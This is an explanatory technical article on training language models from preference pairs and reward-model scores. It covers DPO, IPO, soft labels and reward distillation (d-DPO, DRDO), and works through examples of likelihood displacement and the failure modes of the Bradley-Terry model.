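# Training language models on oracle rewards and preference pairs together

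## What are the oracle, the preference data and the reference model?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in building a language model, in which a model that can already follow instructions learns which of its possible answers people like better. Human judgement reaches the model either as a choice between two answers or as a numerical score that a second model gives to each answer. Most methods use only one of these. In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that uses both, called Direct Reward Distillation and policy-Optimization (DRDO). It doesn't need reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error optimisation that earlier methods relied on.

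### One prompt, two responses

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale?" Response A explains that starch in the crumb slowly recrystallises and the loaf turns firm. Response B is "Because it gets old." An annotator reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make a preference pair, with A as the winner and B as the loser. A reward model, which outputs a number instead of text, scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0.

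The label is the same whether the annotator found A far better or chose almost at random. The scores give a margin as well as an order, here a reward difference of 1.0. But they come from a model that may be wrong, while the label comes directly from a person.

To collect such pairs, developers typically sample two responses from a model and ask people to choose between them, though many researchers reuse public datasets. The work on DRDO repeatedly uses two of these, TL;DR and UltraFeedback. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, with human choices and each annotator's confidence. UltraFeedback contains responses to general instructions, with preference labels derived from GPT-4's scores. Both include ambiguous pairs, on which annotators would split about evenly. Nath and colleagues found that the two responses had equal scores in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback pairs.

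People disagree too. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, had volunteers compare summaries from different systems. Two raters agreed 65% of the time in a comparison where one system won 58% of the time, and 87% of the time in a comparison where one system won only 17%. A single label from the first comparison is therefore weak evidence about which summary most people would choose.

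### The policy and the reference model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, its probability is their product, 0.02. Products over hundreds of tokens become too small to compute with reliably, so programs add logarithms instead. Here the sum is −0.69 − 0.92 − 2.30 = −3.91, the log of 0.02. The policy is the model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over responses.

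Before preference training, the policy usually goes through supervised fine-tuning. Developers train it on good responses to many prompts, making each token of those responses more probable. They then keep a frozen copy, the reference model, and continue training the policy. Ideally, the reference model also generated the responses in the preference pairs. When the model that generated them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference on the winning responses to narrow the gap between the reference and the data.

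### From scores to choices

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a reward *r*, and that the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function σ of the difference between their rewards:

$$p(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For the bread example this gives σ(2.0 − 1.0) = σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73, so about 73 of a hundred annotators should pick A. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the differences between them. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, which means the pair is perfectly ambiguous, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

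Because this assumption gives each response a single number, the model cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Nath and colleagues point to a long line of psychological research in which human choices do form such cycles.

The same formula can be used in reverse to train a reward model from preference pairs. The standard method takes a fine-tuned language model, adds a linear layer that outputs a single number, and minimises −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)) over the pairs. For the bread pair the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. The model's scores are a smoothed version of the human judgement in those pairs, extended to new responses, and contain no further human judgement. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can seriously damage the policy.

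### The objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the policy so that its responses score well, with a penalty for straying from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. One can estimate it by sampling many responses from the policy and averaging the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's for each response. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to all responses, and large when the policy often produces responses that the reference model would almost never produce. The number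 β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, so a policy that produces very different text can get high scores that don't reflect its quality. The penalty also keeps the policy's answers varied, whereas training on reward alone would push it towards a single top-scoring answer.

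The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − *r*/β. Since *r*/β is the log of exp(*r*/β), it can move inside the first logarithm, and the quantity becomes log[π / (π_ref · exp(*r*/β))]. The denominator does not yet sum to one over all responses. Call its sum *Z*(*x*) and divide by it. The objective is now the KL divergence between π and a proper probability distribution, minus log *Z*(*x*), which the policy cannot influence. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, only when the two distributions are identical, so the solution is

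$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by the exponential of the reward over β, and rescale. Suppose that A and B are the only possible responses and that the reference model strongly favours the lazy one:

| Response | Score | Reference | Optimal, β = 1 | Optimal, β = 0.5 | Optimal, β = 0.1 |
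|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.9998 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.0002 |

At β = 1 the optimal policy still writes B more often than A, although A has the higher score. This is intended, because the objective weighs reward against divergence from the reference model. Always writing A would give a reward of 2.0 and a divergence of 1.61, for a net of 0.39. Staying at the reference gives a reward of 1.20 with no divergence. The mixture in the table gives a reward of 1.40 and a divergence of 0.11, for a net of about 1.30. A smaller β gives the scores more weight relative to the divergence. If the reference model gives a response a probability of exactly zero, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of β.

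### The implicit reward and the DPO loss

RLHF approaches this solution by sampling from the policy again and again, which is slow and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues instead read the formula backwards. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] + \beta\log Z(x)$$

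The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which measures how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference model, scaled by β. Every policy has an implicit reward, even if nobody trained a reward model. The second term is infeasible to compute in practice because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every response the model could write.

It drops out of differences, though, since it depends on the prompt and not on the response. In the example with β = 1, the implicit reward of A is log(0.40/0.20) ≈ 0.70 and that of B is log(0.60/0.80) ≈ −0.30 (from unrounded probabilities). Adding log *Z* ≈ 1.30 to each recovers the scores 2.0 and 1.0. Subtracting one from the other gives 1.0 with no need for *Z* at all. The Bradley-Terry model uses nothing but the difference, so the implicit reward can take the place of the reward model in its loss. The outcome is the loss of Direct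 Preference Optimization (DPO), where *y_w* is the winner, *y_l* the loser, π_θ the policy in training and r̂ its implicit reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observes, the KL constraint enters the DPO loss only through the reference model's probabilities. The loss has no separate penalty term. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2 ≈ 0.69. At the example's optimal policy, the loss is 0.31. But the loss on that one label keeps falling if the margin grows to 5 or 50, because it does not depend on the score of 1.0. Much of the criticism of DPO starts from this fact.

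DPO made preference training an ordinary supervised problem, with a fixed dataset, a loss and no sampling. In the original experiments on TL;DR, with GPT-4 as judge, its summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on these methods, cites several later comparisons in which DPO and its relatives perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning, and attributes their continued use to simplicity. He also notes that running the reference model beside the policy doubles the memory needed, unless one computes its log-probabilities for the whole dataset beforehand and stores them.

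### Knowledge distillation

The other half of DRDO comes from knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble in 2006. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its present name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and explained why it works. A good classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives small probabilities to the wrong answers too, and rates a garbage truck as far likelier than a carrot. These probabilities contain useful information about how to generalise that the label "BMW" lacks. In the 2015 paper's test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146, but the small network made 74 when it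 was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities. Hinton and his colleagues got the best results by keeping the true labels as a second term in the loss, usually with a considerably lower weight.

The two signals in the bread example fit this scheme closely. "A beats B" is the hard label, and the scores 2.0 and 1.0, which imply a 73 to 27 split, are the teacher's softer output. Reward distillation trains a model to reproduce the difference between such scores. The digit result may not carry over, because the teacher there was larger and far better regularised than the student, whereas a reward model may be no larger than the policy it teaches. Teachers with the same architecture as the student have sometimes helped in other settings, so it is worth testing whether they help here.

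### Two meanings of "oracle"

The papers on reward distillation call certain reward models oracles, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) train an oracle on the human choices in TL;DR and then discard those choices. The oracle relabels every pair and later scores the summaries that the trained policies write. The reward models used to train the policies are separate, and Fisch and colleagues train them on deliberately skewed samples of the relabelled pairs. Because the oracle supplies all the labels, the experiment treats its scores as correct and tests how well each method recovers them from distorted data. The labels and the final evaluation therefore share one standard, but the results are weak evidence of what people would think of the summaries. The oracle also tends to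 favour length, preferring the longer response in 61% of the pairs where one is clearly longer.

In DRDO, the oracle is the teacher model. Nath and colleagues train it on the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a small term that preserves its ability to write text, and then freeze it. The policy learns from the oracle's scores and from the original labels. The oracle only estimates human preference, so it can be wrong, and the policy can inherit its mistakes. In the UltraFeedback experiments, DRDO's policies are also judged by the same oracle they were trained on, which gives them an advantage over policies trained by DPO.

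Both oracles are trained models, and both make mistakes about what people prefer. The case for these methods depends largely on two questions. The first is whether training needs a reference model. RLHF and DPO use one to keep the policy near text on which the rewards can be trusted, but Nath and colleagues argue that this interferes with learning preferences, and DRDO drops it. The second is whether one reward model is enough, or whether a policy needs an ensemble to avoid learning the errors of any single model. DRDO uses a single reward model. Fisch and colleagues found that an ensemble generally did best when their skewed data favoured short summaries, and that a single reward model did best when the data favoured long ones.

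## What goes wrong when a policy learns from preference labels alone?

The DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(*u*), where *u* is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The loss falls from 0.69 at *u* = 0 to 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10, but it never reaches zero, so no finite value of *u* minimises it.

### A loss with no lowest point

Fisch and colleagues extend this observation to whole datasets in their Proposition 1. They assume that every pair has one label, that no response appears in more than one pair, and that the policy can set the probability of each response separately. Training can then widen the gap on one pair without changing the gap on any other. The total loss approaches its minimum only as every gap goes to infinity.

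The problem comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts win rates by applying a logistic function to the difference in reward. A response that wins its only comparison has a 100% win rate, which the model can match only with an infinite reward difference. One annotator's hesitant choice therefore has the same effect on the loss as a unanimous vote.

The result holds for any β. Reaching *u* = 5 with β = 1 means multiplying the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by about 150. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹. With a larger β, the policy has therefore moved less at any given loss, but moving further still lowers the loss. In the RLHF objective, the rewards are finite, so β does determine where the policy ends up.

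Corollary 1 describes the policies at the minimum. The loser's probability must go to zero and the winner's must stay above zero, however slightly. The remaining probability can go anywhere. Take the bread example again, with a third response C that is gibberish and appears nowhere in the data:

| Response | Reference | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (winner) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B (loser) | 0.70 | 0.0009 | 0.000001 |
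| C (not in the data) | 0.10 | 0.0991 | 0.998999 |
| DPO loss, β = 1 | 0.69 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Both trained policies make A a thousand times as probable as B, so they have the same loss. Policy 1 behaves as the developers wanted, but Policy 2 writes gibberish almost every time.

The corollary shows only that the loss permits Policy 2, not that training leads there. A language model cannot set each response's probability separately, because the same parameters produce all of them, and training stops long before any gap is infinite. Fisch and colleagues reply that their assumptions are closer to practice than they look. Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, or a few at most, and policies have billions of parameters, far more than the number of pairs.

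### Where the probability goes

To find out which way training moves, Fisch and colleagues study a much simpler policy, a bag-of-words model. It has one adjustable score per word and ignores word order, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose the winner is "starch turns firm", the loser is "starch turns old", and the vocabulary consists of these four words, all equally likely at first. The shared words cancel out of the gap. Each training step raises the score of "firm", lowers the score of "old" by the same amount, and leaves the other two scores alone. With β = 1 and the starting model as the reference:

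| Change in score | Loss | Winner | Loser | "firm firm firm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.021 | 0.0028 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.0086 | 0.00016 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0019 | 0.000005 | 0.75 |

The winner's probability rises a little at first and then drops well below its starting point. As "firm" becomes more likely, "starch" and "turns" become rare, and the winner contains all three words. By the last row, the policy writes "firm firm firm" three times out of four, although nobody preferred it.

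Fisch and colleagues prove two general versions of this. First, an upper limit on the winner's probability falls with every step, although the probability itself may still rise for a while, as it does here. Second, probability moves towards responses that repeat the word whose count in the winner most exceeds its count in the loser. The damage is fastest when the two responses are nearly the same, because the loss gives no support to the words they share. Stopping early only partly helps, since a step count that suits near-identical pairs leaves more distinct ones undertrained.

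Preferred responses lose probability in real language models too. A real model would not collapse into "firm firm firm" this easily, though, because it predicts each word from the words before it.

### Falling winners in real models

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement. The average log-probability of the winners ends lower than it started, even though the loss falls during training. Displacement is benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the winner, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

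They tested it in about the simplest setting possible. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in one token. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The probabilities below show the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Winner over loser | Winner's probability | Words of a different meaning that gained |
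|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. In the first row, training a model to prefer "No" taught it to answer "Yes". Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to interference between many examples or many tokens, or to the fine-tuning stage. With one prompt and one token there is no such interference, and displacement also occurred without fine-tuning.

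Razin and colleagues explain this geometrically. A language model represents each token as a vector, and a token's score depends on how well its vector matches the model's internal state. To raise the score of "No" relative to "Never", training moves that state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose the vectors are positions on a line, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Moving the state one unit in that direction raises the score of "Yes" by 1, lowers "No" by 1 and lowers "Never" by 2. "No" has risen relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has risen relative to both.

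For longer responses, the researchers define a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The score is *a·b* − ‖*a*‖², where *a* is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the winner's tokens and *b* is the same sum over the loser's tokens. Pairs with high scores contribute most to displacement. In a safety test, they used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised term that makes the winners more probable.

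Later measurements suggest that displacement is common but not inevitable, and that its severity varies. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihood of both winners and losers drops sharply on test data after DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) gives an example from a small model, Pythia-410M, in which both likelihoods can fall while the separation between them improves. In a model that handles images and text, *ACPO* (2026) finds that the winner's implicit reward rises briefly and then declines to about +2, while the loser's falls to −25. This case is relatively mild, because a positive implicit reward means that the winner was still more probable than under the reference model. In one experiment by Nath and colleagues, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy on UltraFeedback, DPO made the winners more probable, by about as much as DRDO did.

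Lowering the probability of a correct answer probably matters most on tasks where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO degraded performance on mathematics and reasoning, and points out that probability taken from a correct solution has few other correct solutions to move to.

Two recent papers look for the cause in how DPO handles its penalty. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, rewrite the DPO loss and find that the standard version oversimplifies a regularising term. They argue that restoring the full term determines the absolute probabilities, which the standard loss leaves undetermined. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the RLHF objective, whose penalty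 covers every response the model could write, leads to the same DPO loss as a second objective whose penalty covers only responses in the dataset. The second objective does not penalise moving probability to responses outside the dataset. If one of those outside responses has a reward at least as high as those in the dataset, the best policy under this objective gives every response in the dataset, including the preferred ones, at most 37% of its reference probability.

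The 37% is 1/*e*. If *t* is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, the KL penalty adds up terms of the form *t* log *t*, which is lowest at *t* = 1/*e*, not at *t* = 1. Summed over all responses, the penalty is still lowest when the policy matches the reference, but this doesn't hold for a sum over only a handful of them. Pipano and colleagues replace the function with ½(log *t*)², which is lowest at *t* = 1. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, is DPO with β divided by *t*, so the pull towards the reference gets stronger as *t* falls. In their tests it reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. Their proof again concerns what the DPO loss allows, since the same loss also fits the original objective.

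The more common remedy is the supervised term on the winners. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that winners mostly kept their probability in training with this term, but it did not test the same training without it. The policies still lost ability on tasks outside the training target, so keeping the winners' probability stable does not guarantee a good policy. The same paper cites a comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after correction for multiple tests.

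### Ambiguous pairs with one label or many

Nath and colleagues have a different complaint. They argue that DPO fails to learn from ambiguous pairs, because its updates all but vanish on them. One can check this by differentiating the loss. For a pair with one label,

$$\frac{d}{du}\big[-\log\sigma(u)\big] = \sigma(u) - 1$$

The derivative of −log σ(*u*) is −0.5 at *u* = 0 and negative for every finite *u*, so training always widens the gap. Suppose many annotators label the same pair and split evenly. Half the labels contribute −log σ(*u*) and the other half −log σ(−*u*), so the derivative of the average loss is σ(*u*) − 0.5.

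| Gap *u* | One label | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.27 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.05 | +0.45 |

A positive value means training narrows the gap. With an even split, training therefore brings *u* back to zero from either side, and *u* stays there.

Lemma 1 in the DRDO paper formalizes this complaint in three parts. In part (a), the probability ratio inside the implicit reward gap tends to 1 on ambiguous pairs (equivalently, *u* tends to 0), and the policy underfits. In part (b), if ambiguous pairs are rare and DPO estimates the preference as certain, the ratio tends to infinity. In part (c), the losers' probabilities go to zero and the remaining probability goes to everything else, as in Fisch and colleagues' corollary.

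Part (a) is correct for the average over repeated labels, but it is wrong for a pair with one label, and so is the conclusion about vanishing updates. Every pair starts with a gap of *u* = 0, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and at that gap the update has half its maximum strength. If a gap of zero cancelled the update, DPO could never learn anything. In the paper's proof of part (c), ambiguous pairs also have one label each and their gaps go to infinity, which contradicts the claim that their gaps are zero.

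If people split evenly between two responses, a reward gap of zero fits the data under the Bradley-Terry model, and the policy should keep the reference model's relative probabilities for the two. The danger with a single label per pair is that the policy overfits, becoming ever more certain about a preference that was close to an even split.

Part (a) may still describe something real, because a language model shares its parameters across pairs. Suppose there are a hundred ambiguous pairs, each with a long answer and a short one, and the long answer won in fifty of them. The pushes towards longer and shorter answers cancel, even though each pair has only one label, so the policy correctly learns nothing general about length. Pushes specific to one pair's wording do not cancel, and a large enough model can memorise them.

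Nath and colleagues found that 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback have equal scores. If the same share holds for the roughly 61,000 training pairs they used, about 10,000 of those pairs have a winner that the scores do not support. Equal scores are only a proxy for ambiguity, because GPT-4 may give two answers the same score when most people would choose one of them. Nath and colleagues also distinguish such pairs from flipped labels, where one answer is clearly better but the dataset records the other as the winner.

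### A tie that breaks the Bradley-Terry model

Their other argument about ties uses a three-response example adapted from Munos and colleagues. They start with preferences that the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, then change one comparison to a tie.

| Share who prefer | Original | With a tie |
|---|---|---|
| *y₂* over *y₁* | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| *y₃* over *y₁* | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| *y₂* over *y₃* | 9/11 | 1/2 |

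Rewards of 0, log 9 ≈ 2.20 and log 2 ≈ 0.69 reproduce the original column exactly. No rewards reproduce the second column, because the tie requires *y₂* and *y₃* to have equal rewards, while the comparisons with *y₁* require 2.20 for one and 0.69 for the other.

Nath and colleagues then restrict the policy, so that it must write *y₁* exactly twice as often as *y₂*. This stands in for the pull of a reference model that has those proportions. Under the restriction, the policy with the highest reward writes *y₁* two thirds of the time and *y₂* one third, for an average of 2.20/3 ≈ 0.73. Always writing *y₃* gives 0.69. But people prefer *y₃* to the mixture. In the original column its chance of winning is

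$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{11} = \tfrac{50}{99} \approx 0.505$$

and with the tie it is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{11}{18} \approx 0.611$$

The preference gap (the excess over one half) rises roughly twentyfold, from about 0.005 to 0.111. (The paper writes the second gap as 4/18, which should be 2/18, but its decimal is right.) A single tie therefore greatly increases the conflict between maximising reward and satisfying preferences.

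The arithmetic is correct, but the example supports a weaker claim. The conflict exists before the tie, in data that the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, so it must come from the restriction on the policy. Without that restriction, *y₂* is best by both measures in the original column.

The calculation also keeps the old rewards after the preferences have changed. That is reasonable only if annotators almost never compare *y₂* with *y₃*, so that the tie hardly affects the fit. If they compare all three pairs equally often, refitting the model gives rewards of about 0, 1.47 and 1.12. The mixture then averages 0.49 and *y₃* alone gives 1.12, so the same policy is best for both reward and preference.

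Nath and colleagues separately prove a more general point, which still holds. When the Bradley-Terry model cannot match people's preferences, the rewards it produces depend on which pairs the annotators saw. The two sets of rewards for the tie are an example. This is equally a problem for DPO and for reward models trained with the same loss, including DRDO's oracle.

### Finite targets without an oracle

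Two remedies for endless gaps need only the labels. One is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed as a more robust alternative to DPO. Let *h* be the gap without the factor β, that is *h* = *u*/β. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error around a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{\tau}\right)^2$$

The loss is zero at *h* = 1/τ and rises beyond it, so τ sets a target value for *h*, which β in DPO cannot do. At τ = 1, training stops when the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is 2.7 times its value under the reference model. At τ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Fisch and colleagues note that IPO is the special case of reward distillation in which every winner has a reward of 1 and every loser a reward of 0.

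If many people label one pair and a share *p* of them choose the first response, the IPO loss is lowest at *h* = (2*p* − 1)/τ. An even split gives zero and a unanimous vote gives 1/τ, whereas under DPO a unanimous vote gives infinity. With a single label, however, an ambiguous pair gets the same target as an obvious one, 1/τ. Nath and colleagues also object that IPO cannot capture how strong a preference is.

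Because the target is fixed, adding a consistent label can shrink the gap between two responses when pairs overlap. Suppose annotators prefer *y₂* to *y₁* and *y₃* to *y₂*, and the reference model assigns all three the same probability. IPO puts *y₃* above *y₁* by 2/τ. A third label ranking *y₃* above *y₁* should increase confidence in the order, but its target is only 1/τ, and the best compromise between the three targets reduces the gap to 4/(3τ). Fisch and colleagues prove this for chains of any length.

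The other remedy is to replace the hard label with a soft one, the probability *p* that people prefer the first response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\,p\log\sigma(u) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-u)$$

Its derivative is σ(*u*) − *p*, so training stops at *u* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). That is 0 for an even split, 0.62 for 65%, 1.0 for 73% and 2.9 for 95%. A hard label sets *p* = 1, so the gap has no finite limit. Label smoothing, a common treatment for flipped labels, uses the same *p* for every pair. At *p* = 0.9, every gap stops at 2.2, which prevents unlimited growth but still treats ambiguous and obvious pairs alike.

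Neither remedy determines how probable the winner should be. *C2-DPO* (2025) explains why for losses with a target *p*. Each pair has two unknown probabilities, and the target supplies only one equation. In the bread example with β = 1 and *p* = 0.73, a policy that gives A 0.40 and B 0.52 meets the target, and so does one that gives A 0.004 and B 0.005 and writes gibberish the rest of the time. IPO also leaves the winner's probability undetermined, and Razin and colleagues saw similar displacement when they repeated their single-token tests with it.

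Soft labels also need a source for *p*. Several annotators per pair would provide one, but most datasets have only one label per pair. The confidence ratings in TL;DR are a partial substitute, although someone has to decide what probability a rating of 3 out of 9 stands for. A reward model can estimate *p* even for unlabelled pairs, but its estimates are only as good as its training data.

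## How does a policy learn an oracle's reward differences?

Reward distillation trains the policy on the differences between a reward model's scores, rather than converting those scores into a probability for a soft label.

### The d-DPO loss

As in the derivation of DPO, β log *Z*(*x*) cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, so the optimal policy satisfies

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \hat r_{\text{opt}}(x,y_1) - \hat r_{\text{opt}}(x,y_2)$$

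The left side is the oracle's reward difference. The right side is the policy's implicit reward difference, with r̂_opt standing for the optimal policy's implicit reward. A policy that is still in training won't satisfy the equation, so Fisch and colleagues square the gap between the two sides and average it over pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)\sim\rho}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - [\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)]\big)^2\Big]$$

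Here ρ is the distribution that the training pairs come from, and r̂ is the implicit reward of the policy in training. The method is called distilled DPO, or d-DPO. The oracle in this loss is the teacher, a reward model that stays frozen while the policy trains.

Reward differences are enough to train the policy because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. Matching individual scores would require the normalizer *Z*(*x*).

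The loss needs no preference labels, because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both differences and leaves the squared loss unchanged. Developers can sample two responses from a model, score them with the oracle, and train on them. Human choices affect the policy only through the oracle. In the simplest setup, developers train the oracle on a set of preference pairs, then distil it into the policy using the same responses without the labels.

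The responses are already in the dataset and the oracle does not change, so one parallel pass over the data before training can compute every score needed. The training run is then almost identical to DPO's, and the oracle takes up no memory during it. The oracle can therefore be much larger than the policy, whereas in DPO the policy is also the reward model. Fisch and colleagues cite earlier work in which separately trained reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit rewards and generalised better.

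Since the oracle outputs a real number, every pair has a finite target, so this loss cannot push a gap to infinity as DPO can. The target can still be extreme. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 requires the same 22,000-fold change in the probability ratio as IPO at τ = 0.1. The Bradley-Terry loss that usually trains the oracle has no minimum on pairs with one label, so an overtrained oracle can produce very large differences and therefore extreme targets for the policy. Fisch and colleagues argue that a reward model is easy to regularise, but developers still have to prevent these large differences when they train the oracle.

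### When the minimiser is the optimal policy

The optimal policy has zero loss on every pair. Theorem 1 of Fisch and colleagues gives conditions under which no other policy has zero loss, so that minimising the loss maximises the RLHF objective for any β above zero. The reward must be deterministic and finite for every response, and the reference model must give every response a nonzero probability. The training distribution must include every possible pair of responses for every prompt. The minimisation must also range over all policies, not only those that a particular network can represent.

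Any other minimiser must also have zero loss on every pair, so the log-ratio of any two responses' probabilities is the same under both policies. One policy's probabilities are then a constant multiple of the other's. Because both sets of probabilities sum to one, the constant is one and the policies are identical.

The proof holds for any finite scoring function, so the reward need not come from a Bradley-Terry model. But the policy is optimal only for the reward the developers chose. If the oracle scores long answers too highly, perfect distillation produces a policy that writes long answers.

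Take three possible responses and β = 1:

| Response | Reference | Reward | Reference × *e*^reward | Optimal policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.471 | 0.857 |
| B | 0.50 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.433 | −0.143 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.096 | −1.143 |

The fourth column sums to *Z* = 3.137, and dividing each entry by *Z* gives the optimal policy. Before training, all implicit rewards are zero, so the loss on the pair A and B is (1 − 0)² = 1. At the optimum, the implicit reward difference is 0.857 − (−0.143) = 1.000, which equals the reward difference, so the loss is zero. The loss on the pair A and C starts at 4 and also ends at zero.

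B's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.433, although B is better than C. Someone who looked only at B and C would call this likelihood displacement, but it is benign because the probability has moved to A, which is better than both.

Now suppose the oracle scores C at 1, the same as B. The optimal policy becomes 0.405, 0.372 and 0.223. B and C have both lost probability to A, but B is still 5/3 times as likely as C, as it was under the reference model. Any tie preserves the ratio in this way, because equal rewards require equal implicit rewards, which means that both probabilities change by the same factor. So if the oracle gives equal scores to the two responses in an ambiguous pair, d-DPO keeps their relative probabilities the same as under the reference model, whereas DPO would shift them towards whichever response a single label preferred.

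### The loss as a variance

Let *D*(*y*) be the reward of a response minus its implicit reward. The error on a pair is then *D*(*y₁*) − *D*(*y₂*). If the two responses to a prompt are independent draws from the same distribution, expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(D(y_1)-D(y_2))^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[D^2] - 2\,(\mathbb{E}[D])^2 = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(D)$$

The loss is twice the variance of *D*, averaged over prompts. It is zero when *D* is constant across the responses to each prompt, though the constant can differ between prompts. At the optimum, the constant is β log *Z*(*x*), which is 1.143 in the example.

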